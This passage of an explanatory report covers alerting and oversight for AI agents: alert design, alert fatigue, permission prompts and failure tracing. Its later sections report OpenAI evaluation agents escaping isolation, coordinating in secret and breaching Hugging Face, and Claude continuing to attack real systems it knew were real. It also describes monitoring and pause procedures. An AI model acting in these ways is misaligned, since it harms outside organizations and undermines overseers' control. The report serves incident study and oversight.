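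The agent's notes made the file non-empty, which activated these instructions. According to Wu, the model then answered every message from the user with `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and the gateway deleted those replies. The user received nothing, even though each component did what its developers intended.

Wu's team now blocks the agent's ordinary file tools from writing to any file that the runtime handles specially. If the agent tries, the proxy replaces the text with a placeholder that contains only comments, which OpenClaw treats as empty. The agent can still keep notes in files with other names.

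OpenClaw has since changed its design. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the current documentation, says that the checklist now lives in a private database entry, so an agent can't overwrite it by accidentally giving another file the same name. The agent can still replace the checklist through a dedicated tool. Agents now reply `NO_REPLY` when nothing needs attention, but OpenClaw still accepts the old phrase, `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and discards any message that consists only of that phrase, even outside a heartbeat.

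The old phrase can also cause a real warning to be lost. OpenClaw drops the whole heartbeat reply if it begins or ends with `HEARTBEAT_OK` and the rest is no longer than 300 characters. If an agent wrote "The login to the invoicing service expired at 02:10. Renew it and rerun the digest. HEARTBEAT_OK", nobody would receive the warning. According to the documentation, agents should send only the alert text in such cases, so delivery depends on the model following that instruction.

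OpenClaw also skips the heartbeat check, and so sends no message, if it cannot find a private channel to the owner or if the time is outside any active hours the operator has set. If a channel is not ready to deliver an alert, OpenClaw records this and runs the whole heartbeat again a minute later. It does not resend the original text, so the second attempt produces an alert only if the model detects the problem again.

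These choices suit a personal assistant, whose owner doesn't want a message every half hour saying all is well. But when the assistant is quiet, it may have found nothing, skipped its checks or failed to deliver a message. An operator also needs the other kind of heartbeat, in which silence raises an alarm. OpenClaw has a setting that shows the "OK" replies on a chosen channel. The operator could send them to a channel where a program reads them and raises an alarm when they stop.

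### When the repair causes incidents

The tool that compared the registry with crontab was also meant to correct crontab. Wu planned for the risk that a wrong correction could damage the running system, so at first the tool only raised alerts. After every check for a week found all 36 declared jobs in crontab, the team moved the tool to a dry run, in which it showed the lines it would add without adding them. Then they let it make changes by itself.

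The tool later caused three incidents of duplicate crontab entries. Wu attributes them to a combination of factors, including an entry that gave only a job's bare name and a mismatch between formats. This suggests that the tool failed to detect an existing entry, treated the job as missing and added it again. A duplicate entry could make a job run twice, sending a second copy of a digest or using up a quota.

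The trial week could not have revealed this fault because no jobs were missing. It showed that the comparison raised no false alarms, but not what would happen when the tool changed a real crontab. The dry run could show that the new lines were well formed. Testing the rest would have required removing a job from a copy of the crontab, letting the tool restore it, and running the tool again to see whether it left the restored crontab unchanged.

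The duplicates stopped only when the team prevented the audit from making changes. Wu then adopted a standing rule that audits must never alter what they observe. The rule also helps diagnosis, because an audit that changes the system can destroy the evidence of what was wrong with it.

The rule also gives up part of the original repair. Wu describes the tool as removing the need for people to remember to update crontab. If the audit only reports a missing job, a person or a separate program still has to add it. This is a much smaller problem than before, because someone who reads the alert does not need to have remembered anything, but the alert still has to reach that person.

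Wu later advises removing the need for such tools where possible. The missing job and the duplicate entries both arose because the system listed its jobs in both the registry and crontab. A scheduler that read its jobs directly from the registry would not need the second list. Wu now recommends keeping a single representation of each thing and trying to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one. In the five weeks after the team adopted this policy, incidents became less frequent and feature development did not slow, although Wu cautions that other changes may explain the decline in incidents.

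## Choosing what to alert on and what the alert says

An alert can reach someone and still be useless because that person has learned to ignore alerts or cannot tell what this one means. Both problems often start with the alert rules, which determine what triggers an alert and what text it contains.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs fail seriously. A detector catches 95% of the serious failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. Most of its alerts are false because the other runs outnumber the serious failures by almost a thousand to one. The last column shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1%.

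| | 2% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Healthy runs flagged | 199.8 | 10.0 |
| Total alerts per day | 209.3 | 19.5 |
| Alert precision | 4.5% | 48.7% |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 17.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that the detector catches, and *f* the share of healthy runs that it flags, then

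precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With a 2% false-alarm rate, catching every failure would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%, so a team with this detector should reduce false alarms first. For about half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to roughly the failure rate, which here is one in a thousand.

A second check on each alert can help. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, the operator gets 19 alerts a day instead of 209, and nearly half of them are real. But overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%, because the second check discards the alert for roughly one serious failure every two days.

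A published false-alarm percentage can be a share of healthy runs or a share of alerts, so two published figures may not be comparable. The first detector wrongly flags only 2% of healthy runs, yet 95% of its alerts are false. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, warns that false-positive percentages from production alerts and from benchmark tasks don't share a denominator.

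### Six kinds of bad alert

Alerts can also be hard to use for reasons other than low precision. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied more than 4 million alerts that 2,010 rules produced over two years at Huawei Cloud, a large cloud provider.

The researchers selected the 30% of rules whose alerts took longest to process, and every hour in which one region produced more than 200 alerts, about the most a team can handle. They also read the incident reports from those two years. Experienced on-call engineers then judged six of the candidate patterns to be real problems. The researchers asked 18 engineers how much each pattern affected their diagnosis of alerts.

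| Pattern | Example | Engineers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name or description | "Instance x is abnormal" | All 18 saw an effect, and 11 called it high |
| Misleading severity | A high rating that nobody lowered after the service became more fault-tolerant | 16 saw an effect |
| Improper or outdated rule | An alert about processor use that has no effect on customers | 13 called the effect high |
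| Transient or toggling alert | An alert that soon clears itself, or fires and clears repeatedly | 17 saw an effect |
| Repeating alerts | One rule that fires for hours | 17 saw an effect |
| Cascading alerts | A full disk that also sets off database alerts | All 18 saw an effect |

The last two patterns occur in alert storms, which Huawei's engineers face weekly or even daily. One storm produced 2,751 alerts in five hours. A lowest-severity warning about the number of processes in one program made up around 30% of the alerts each hour.

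In the example of cascading alerts, a storage service ran out of disk space at 06:36, and two minutes later a database that relied on it could not save changes. The storage alert was rated "major" and the database alerts "critical", so an engineer who sorted by severity would see the consequences before the cause.

Engineers responded to these floods in four ways. They blocked uninformative alerts, combined duplicates, and used known dependencies between services to trace related alerts to one source. For undocumented dependencies, they used a statistical model, which helped them spot the first few alerts of a spreading fault such as a memory leak. They considered all four methods fairly effective, but the rules behind them needed updating whenever the services changed.

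Blocking is the riskiest of the four, because a blocking rule can stay in place after the reason for it is gone. Yang and colleagues note that teams have trouble detecting outdated blocking rules. The quiet-hours filter in Wu's nine-hour outage shows the harm a badly scoped rule can do. Giving every blocking rule an owner and an expiry date would force someone to reconsider it.

Huawei also had a written procedure for each alert, listing its possible causes and the steps for diagnosing it. Only 4 of the 18 engineers found these procedures helpful. The other 14, including all 10 with more than three years' experience, said the help was limited.

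The study doesn't report what share of the 4 million alerts fell into each pattern, so it shows which problems engineers recognise but not how common each one is. Selecting rules by processing time could also miss a bad alert that engineers dismissed in seconds.

### What a 95% reduction leaves out

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work at a large internet company. One of the company's gaming platforms had been producing about 300,000 alerts a day. The system filters the alerts, summarizes those that remain and proposes changes to the alerting rules.

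The filter adds an artificial alert that fires every minute. Real alerts that keep appearing alongside it probably fire whether or not anything is wrong, so the filter treats them and alerts with similar attributes as noise. In tests on four of the company's systems, it removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts, and the paper's summary figure is 94.8%.

This figure doesn't measure missed failures, since a filter that deleted every alert would score 100%. The relevant measure is recall, the share of critical alerts that the filter keeps. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.92 for the deployed filter. F1 combines recall with precision, so recall could be anywhere from 85% to 100%, and the filter may discard up to about one critical alert in seven. An incident can set off several alerts, so people may still learn of it if the filter discards one, but the paper doesn't report how many incidents lost all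 their alerts. The paper also takes its list of critical alerts from incident reports, which omit any failure that nobody noticed.

Treating constant alerts as noise is reasonable for a busy cloud service, but some real faults also cause constant alerts. If Wu's backup had sent an alert every time it failed for weeks, a filter like this could have learned to hide those alerts. It could also hide the alert that some operators keep firing to test the alarm route, so they would have to exempt that alert.

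About 15,000 alerts a day, or about 10 a minute, still got through on the gaming platform. A language model reads each minute's alerts together with internal documents and past incident tickets. If the model decides that nobody needs to act, the system sends nothing. Otherwise, the model writes a report that lists up to five alerts, the root cause, an explanation, a solution and links to the documents.

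Yu and colleagues tested the summaries on one dataset. The model correctly judged whether anyone needed to act in 98.5% of cases and identified the correct root cause in 90.5%. Without the internal documents, these figures fell to 86.5% and 82.5%. The average time to recover from a failure on the platform dropped from 156 minutes to 21, but this is a before-and-after comparison on one platform, so other changes may have contributed.

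An accuracy of 90.5% means about one diagnosis in ten is wrong, and a wrong diagnosis may sound as plausible as a right one. The alert itself can then contain fail-plausible output, which could lead an engineer to repair the wrong component. Yu and colleagues recognise the danger of hallucination and rely on the retrieved documents to reduce it. The report should also label the cause as the model's suggestion and link to the original alerts so that the engineer can check it.

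The model's decisions to send nothing are harder to check, because no one sees them. If few cases need action, a model can be highly accurate and still miss many of them. For example, if only 15 of the 1,440 minutes in a day called for action, a model that never sent anything would be right about 99% of the time. The paper doesn't break down the 1.5% of wrong decisions into needless reports and missed problems. A team that uses such a model should keep the alerts the model suppresses and have someone read a sample of them.

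AlertGuardian proposed 1,174 changes to alert rules, and engineers accepted 375 of them (32%). The acceptance rate varied greatly with the kind of change.

| Proposed change | Proposals | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a duplicate rule | 194 | 158 | 81% |
| Merge rules for similar alerts | 385 | 111 | 29% |
| Adjust a threshold | 310 | 76 | 25% |
| Add a time condition, such as ignoring nightly restarts | 285 | 30 | 11% |

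AlertGuardian tests its proposed rules on past alerts to confirm that they would still catch every critical one. Engineers rejected two-thirds of the proposals anyway, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge of these changes. A rule that works on past alerts may still miss a future failure, and building a nightly quiet period into an alert is risky.

### Permission prompts

Much of the recent evidence on alert fatigue with agents concerns permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve an action such as running a command. Like an alert, a prompt interrupts someone and works only if they read it.

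According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

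An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People rejected only six that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with the classifier, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The testers also had less to lose in the test environment than in their own projects.

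Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may disagree with plans more often because a plan involves choices about how to do the work. They may also find a plan easier to judge than a command, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms they understand.

Prompts that users cannot judge also contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

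*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found similar habits. (This is Yinan Wu, not the Wu who recorded the 22 incidents.) Of those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% among the others.

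Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not random, so the survey cannot show that inspecting diffs causes more careful review.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that extra transparency does not always make oversight easier. It suggests that tools highlight important actions and unexpected behavior, and that prompts show whether the user can undo the action. A prompt that reads "This will permanently delete 214 files outside the project folder" would do both.

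### Finding the step that failed

Once an alert is confirmed as real, someone has to find out what happened, usually by reading the trace of the agent's run. Many teams now have traces, but they don't necessarily read them. *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tracing software, found that 89% of organizations had some way of observing their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, although the two surveys differed in both their respondents and their questions.

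An article from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes how one team handles hundreds of agent sessions a day. A program checks each finished trace for loops, high costs and tool errors, and people read only the traces it flags. The team also sends an alert when a session costs several times the agent's recent average. The cost alert works for an agent that calls the same tool over and over, but it would miss the false invoice digest, which probably cost less than usual because the tool returned no invoices to process. An alert for unusually low costs might catch that.

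Tracing a failure by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled the decisive error in each of 184 logs of failed runs. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. At that rate, tracing the 9.5 real failures a day in the opening example would take more than four hours, on top of the time spent reading the alerts.

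Language models are faster but often name the wrong step. The best method in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 test found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models and added its own method, which maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the mistake.

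| Method | Exact step | Within three steps | Exact step, when researchers planted the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% |

The ranges cover the three models. The first two columns use the 184 logs from 2025, and the last uses 300 logs from a newer benchmark. Both methods do much better on planted errors, so tests that use them may overstate how well the methods perform on ordinary failures. The gap between the methods nearly disappears when an answer within three steps of the error counts as correct. That is often precise enough for an alert, because an engineer can read the neighboring steps.

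These scores treat the experts' labels as correct, which is a weakness given how unsure the experts were. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found inconsistent and mistaken labels in another benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). TRAIL's 148 traces contained 841 errors, more than five each on average, so there may not be a single failing step to find. Models also disagree with each other. For *ReCast* (2026), researchers asked three models to name the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, and 384 had to go to people because there was no majority.

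Part of the disagreement may be about what "the failing step" means. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The invoice digest went off course when the service refused the login, but the agent could not have renewed the login itself. The run could still have been corrected later, when the tool returned an empty list instead of an error. An alert can include both steps, as "first error" and "suspected point of repair", as long as it marks the second as a guess.

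### Deciding what to send

Four rules follow from this evidence and from older practice at companies that run large services.

An alert should fire when users are being harmed. Google's site reliability handbook distinguishes symptoms (what is broken) from causes (why) and advises teams to put more effort into detecting symptoms. Huawei's experience supports this, since a busy processor often makes no difference to customers. Watching for harm also catches problems whose causes nobody predicted. An agent usually does harm through the content of its output or through its actions, so the check has to compare these with something outside the agent, such as the number of unpaid invoices in the invoicing service. Google makes an exception for a cause that will definitely do harm soon. A quota exhausted an hour before the evening digest would qualify.

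A system should page someone only if they must act now. The results from Anthropic's testers support Google's warning about sending too many pages. To decide, a team can ask what would get worse if the alert waited until morning. If the runtime has already marked the invoice section of the digest as unchecked, renewing the login can wait until the operator starts work. If the agent also sends payment reminders and might send them to customers who have already paid, the system should page someone to stop it right away.

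Repeated failures belong in one alert. If the evening digest fails twice for the same reason, the operator should see one open alert with a count of two and the times of the first and latest failures. The software should group failures by their original cause, because grouping by message would combine every "HTTP 502" into one alert, whether an exceeded quota or a crashed server caused it. It should also notify the operator again if the problem spreads, for example when the count rises from 2 to 200.

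Everything else that may need attention, including recovered errors, frequent retries, switches to a fallback model and alerts suppressed by a filter, should go to a queue that someone reviews at a fixed time. If nobody reviews the queue, people will miss these problems just as they would in an unread log. The queue also needs a size limit. At five minutes per item, a daily half-hour review covers six items, so a team that regularly receives more has to combine items, fix their causes or delete some of the rules that generate them.

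The reviewer could also read a few runs that no detector flagged. This works well for finding common problems but poorly for rare ones. In the opening example, 100 randomly chosen runs a day would include a serious failure only about once every ten days.

### Rewriting the 502

Wu's operators received the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" after three programs had stripped the cause from the error. The table shows what a usable alert about the same failure might contain. It lists the causes Wu found, with invented times.

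| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed | The evening digest, for the second day in a row |
| Since when | First failure yesterday at 20:00; latest today at 20:00 |
| Whom it affects | The owner, who has received no digest since the day before yesterday |
| Original cause | The fallback provider refused the request because the free allowance is used up |
| What the system tried | It skipped the primary provider, whose circuit breaker is open, and called the fallback provider |
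| What is unknown | Why calls to the primary provider are failing |
| Owner of the problem | The operator on duty |
| Next decision | Buy more quota tonight, or skip the digest and move the daytime jobs tomorrow |
| Raw evidence | Links to the trace of the failed run and to the provider's full response |

Huawei's alerts include a title, severity, time, duration, service name and location. AlertGuardian's reports add a cause and a proposed solution. Neither has a field for what is still unknown or one for what the system has already tried, which would save the operator from repeating it. A field for unknowns is especially important when a language model helps write the alert. The experiments on failed tools suggest that models invent less when they have a set place to report a failure, and a field for unknowns may have the same effect, though the experiments didn't test this.

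Ordinary code can fill in most of the table. The runtime has data on which job failed, when it failed and which providers it called, so it should copy these facts into the table and leave only the explanation to the model. If the software cannot determine an entry, it should write "unknown" rather than omit the field.

The operator may first see the alert on a phone at night, so the opening lines have to work without the rest:

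> The evening digest failed for the second day. The fallback model's free allowance has run out, and the primary provider is unavailable. You can either buy more quota tonight, or skip the digest and move the daytime jobs tomorrow.

An alert's title needs particular care. Huawei's engineers used the title to look up the procedure for handling the alert, so a vague title could also keep them from finding that procedure.

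An alert needs a named owner, because when it goes to a whole team, each member can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The team also has to agree in advance on what happens if the owner doesn't respond.

### What the operator and the user each need

The operator needs enough information to repair the system, while the user needs to know which results to distrust and what to do in the meantime. If the manager who reads the invoice digest were told only that a login had expired, she would have to work out that the zero is wrong.

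The failure's start time helps the operator find out what changed in the system and lets the manager identify which earlier digests were false. In the sample incident report, the manager had received 11 digests with an unreliable invoice count by the time the bookkeeper noticed. Renewing the login corrects the next digest but not the decisions the manager based on those 11.

| | Message |
|---|---|
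| To the operator | The digest's login to the invoicing service expired last Tuesday at 02:10. All 11 digests since then may show too few overdue invoices. Renew the login, rerun today's digest and confirm that its count matches the invoicing service. |
| To the manager | The number of overdue invoices may have been too low in every digest since last Tuesday. Please don't rely on those figures. We will send a corrected list today, and you may need to chase payments that the digests left out. |

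The messages also have different deadlines. The operator can sometimes wait until morning to make a repair, but the manager needs the warning before she acts on the digest. The warning is safest in the digest, next to the number it concerns, because a separate message could arrive later or go unread.

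## When people receive a warning and do not stop the system

An alert can reach people who understand it, and the system may still keep running because nobody decides to stop it. This happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. (Wu's assistant invented its crisis at Hugging Face, but this one was real.)

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep them away from outside systems. In trying to score well, the agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board, got around the isolation and attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI asked two research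 groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This happened in internal testing, not in a service for customers.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI staff received three warnings before the breach, which ran from 11 to 13 July, and a fourth after it.

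| Date | Who knew | How they classified it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | Security responders and on-call staff | Suspicious network activity that came from an evaluation | The evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Incident responders, and leaders who did not know about the message board | A compromised internal service | Repair the service, then resume on 7 July |
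| 19 July | Incident responders | Unusual account activity, which they later traced to ExploitGym | Stop the evaluation |

The May warning is the least documented. A team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. Three weeks before the report came out, OpenAI described the message boards as undetected, according to Eastland in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*. That is accurate only for the board's first two weeks, since the first message dates from 12 May.

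In June, a security monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal software package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the same account of that decision, and neither source gives a reason for it.

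One plausible reason responders did not stop the system is that the evaluation asked its agents to carry out attacks, so signs of an attack looked normal. But the package service was not one of the agents' assigned targets. Tracing the activity to an evaluation did not show whether the agents were allowed to do it, only where it came from. The agents had also gained administrator rights over the package service the evening before. The June responders apparently missed this, since OpenAI describes responders finding it only in July.

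The July warning began as an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found that somebody had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported a flaw to the software's vendor. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or realize that the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board during these repairs and believed it had fixed the problem. Both accounts could be true if the staff who rebuilt the service removed the board without telling those leaders what it was.

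The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), within about a day of the restart, and had a new message board by that afternoon. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. The fourth alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

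Nine days passed between the first successful attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind it. But if the failure started with the forbidden internet access in May, a team noticed it at about the time it occurred. Incident reports should therefore record both when someone first learned of a failure and when someone with the authority to act learned of it.

### What the responders lacked

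Nobody seems to have connected the warnings. The team in May had seen forbidden internet access, and the responders in June had seen agents using the package service to move through the network. Someone with both observations would have known that agents were in contact with each other, had already been online and were now looking for other ways through the network, which is much more alarming than one burst of network probing. A shared incident log that listed the affected service for each entry could have helped, because a search for the package service on 27 June might have brought up the observation from May.

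The staff also had no suitable category for what they saw. OpenAI acknowledges that new kinds of agent behavior do not always fit its existing safety or security categories. An agent that ignores the limits of its own test can look like a security incident, an outage, or an ordinary part of testing. Contact between agents was not clearly wrong either. In a post that accompanied the report, OpenAI explains that agents are meant to be isolated from each other in most training and evaluation settings, but that it lets some of them delegate work to others. A person who saw two agents exchanging messages would have had to check whether that run allowed it.

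OpenAI is now writing a list, graded by severity, of events that staff must escalate. It will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The June alert would have met these criteria, so staff would have had to escalate it even if nobody foresaw an attack on another company.

The last gap was in ownership and authority. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, which leaves open who made the decision. Forlini adds that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to pause work, isolate a system, inform outsiders or approve a restart, which suggests that this authority was unclear in June.

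This explanation relies heavily on inference from the repairs OpenAI has announced. OpenAI does not say why the team in May did not alert the responsible leaders, or whether it tried to. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The outside review cannot fill this gap because, as Forlini reports, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which was after the decisions in May and June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July.

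### Anthropic's unread records

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which made up three incidents, Claude had gained access to the systems of real organizations, and the evidence had not reached anyone at Anthropic before the review. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests.

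| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents take place |
| 23 July | The review begins; Anthropic finds suspicious records and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | It identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organizations |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |

The earliest incidents went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April they occurred, and the review took two days to find them. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, because the information was there, some of it quite explicit, and nobody had looked. In all four runs of the most serious incident, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its written reasoning that it was dealing with a real system, but continued. In another incident, a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own.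 That was better behavior, but Anthropic didn't learn about it until the review.

Casual reading would probably not have found these runs. There were only six among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner, and it plans to expand its continuous monitoring. The review was possible only because the company had kept these logs longer than the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues describe.

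Anthropic stopped every cybersecurity evaluation on the first day, when it knew only that Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI's responders in June had firmer evidence of a problem and let the run continue. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because by 23 July everyone at Anthropic knew what had happened at Hugging Face, and stopping the evaluations would have been easy to defend even if the alarm had proved false.

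### Delays between organizations

The people harmed by a failure often work elsewhere and cannot see the system that caused it. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Their only warning came from Anthropic, three days after it identified the incidents. Those three days included a weekend, and Anthropic gives no other explanation for the gap. Stolen credentials usually work until their owner replaces them, so such a delay can matter more to the affected organization than the quality of the final report.

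OpenAI moved faster at this stage. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, before it knew this was the same attack. Hugging Face's reply helped establish the connection, because its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside account the agents had used. The two companies had been in touch since 17 July and might have found the link three days earlier if they had compared technical details then, but OpenAI still considered itself a possible victim.

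An outside party may also detect harm from an AI system without knowing whom to warn. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded a harmful package to a public software registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Claude had signed up with an ordinary email address, so the registry had no obvious way to tell that it should contact Anthropic.

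Fortune (2026) describes a less certain case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki to communicate. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who studied the wiki concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down, but the evidence is circumstantial. If they are right, OpenAI stopped the system but apparently did not disclose the episode, leaving the moderators to work out what had been writing on their site.

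The law only partly covers such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked of the agents and what the agents did. That would help investigators afterward, but to limit the damage, the affected organization needs a short private message as soon as there is credible evidence, even if the investigation has barely started. OpenAI's plan mentions informing affected parties but sets no deadline.

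### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has expanded its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. The monitors are connected to a new procedure for alerting people. Some parts of the procedure were already in use in August, and others were still planned.

| Part of the procedure | What OpenAI describes | Status in August 2026 |
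|---|---|---|
| Notice | Security and research staff hear of concerning activity within 30 minutes after a monitor flags it | A goal |
| Page | The most severe alerts page someone at any hour | In use |
| Authority | The people paged may end the experiment | In use |
| Default pause | If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they pause the activity | What OpenAI expects of staff |
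| No response | The system ends the evaluation by itself if nobody responds to the page | In development |
| Shutdown tool | Responders can find and halt evaluations across the company by type | In development |
| Severity levels and decision rights | A written protocol covers which events to escalate and who decides | In development |

The default pause is the most important change because the run now stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, whereas in June somebody had to make a case for stopping it. Responders are usually still unsure half an hour into an incident, and they no longer have to persuade anyone to stop the run.

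If the deadlines had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have heard by 12:33 and had until 13:03 to rule out a real problem. The alert came from a security tool, not one of the new monitors, so this assumes the same rule covers both. At 14:43, an agent gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. A pause at 13:03 would have come an hour and 40 minutes before the agent gained access, provided that responders could carry it out quickly.

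The rule's weak point is the term "false positive". The June alert correctly reported that the agents were probing the network, but a responder could still call it a false positive because the activity had a known and apparently harmless source. If OpenAI's staff use the term that way, the new rule would have allowed the same decision in June. The rule would be safer if responders had to show that the agents had permission for what they did, rather than only explain where the activity came from.

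### The cost of false stops

Pausing by default will cause some unnecessary pauses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the same comparison of expected harm as the choice between failing open and failing closed. If a missed incident does 200 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is better whenever more than one in 201 unresolved alerts is real.

A team also has to choose how long responders may investigate before they pause the system. Suppose it gets 20 severe pages a month, only one of which is real, and responders can dismiss 15 of the 19 false ones within 30 minutes. A 30-minute limit would then lead to four needless pauses, and if each lasts eight hours, the team loses 32 hours of work. With a 60-minute limit, responders might dismiss two more false pages and save 16 of those hours, but a real incident would run for another half hour.

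In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. An extra half hour might have been tolerable at that pace. The June decision came 14 days before the breach. Having a deadline therefore matters much more than whether it is 30 or 60 minutes, although the length would matter more with faster agents.

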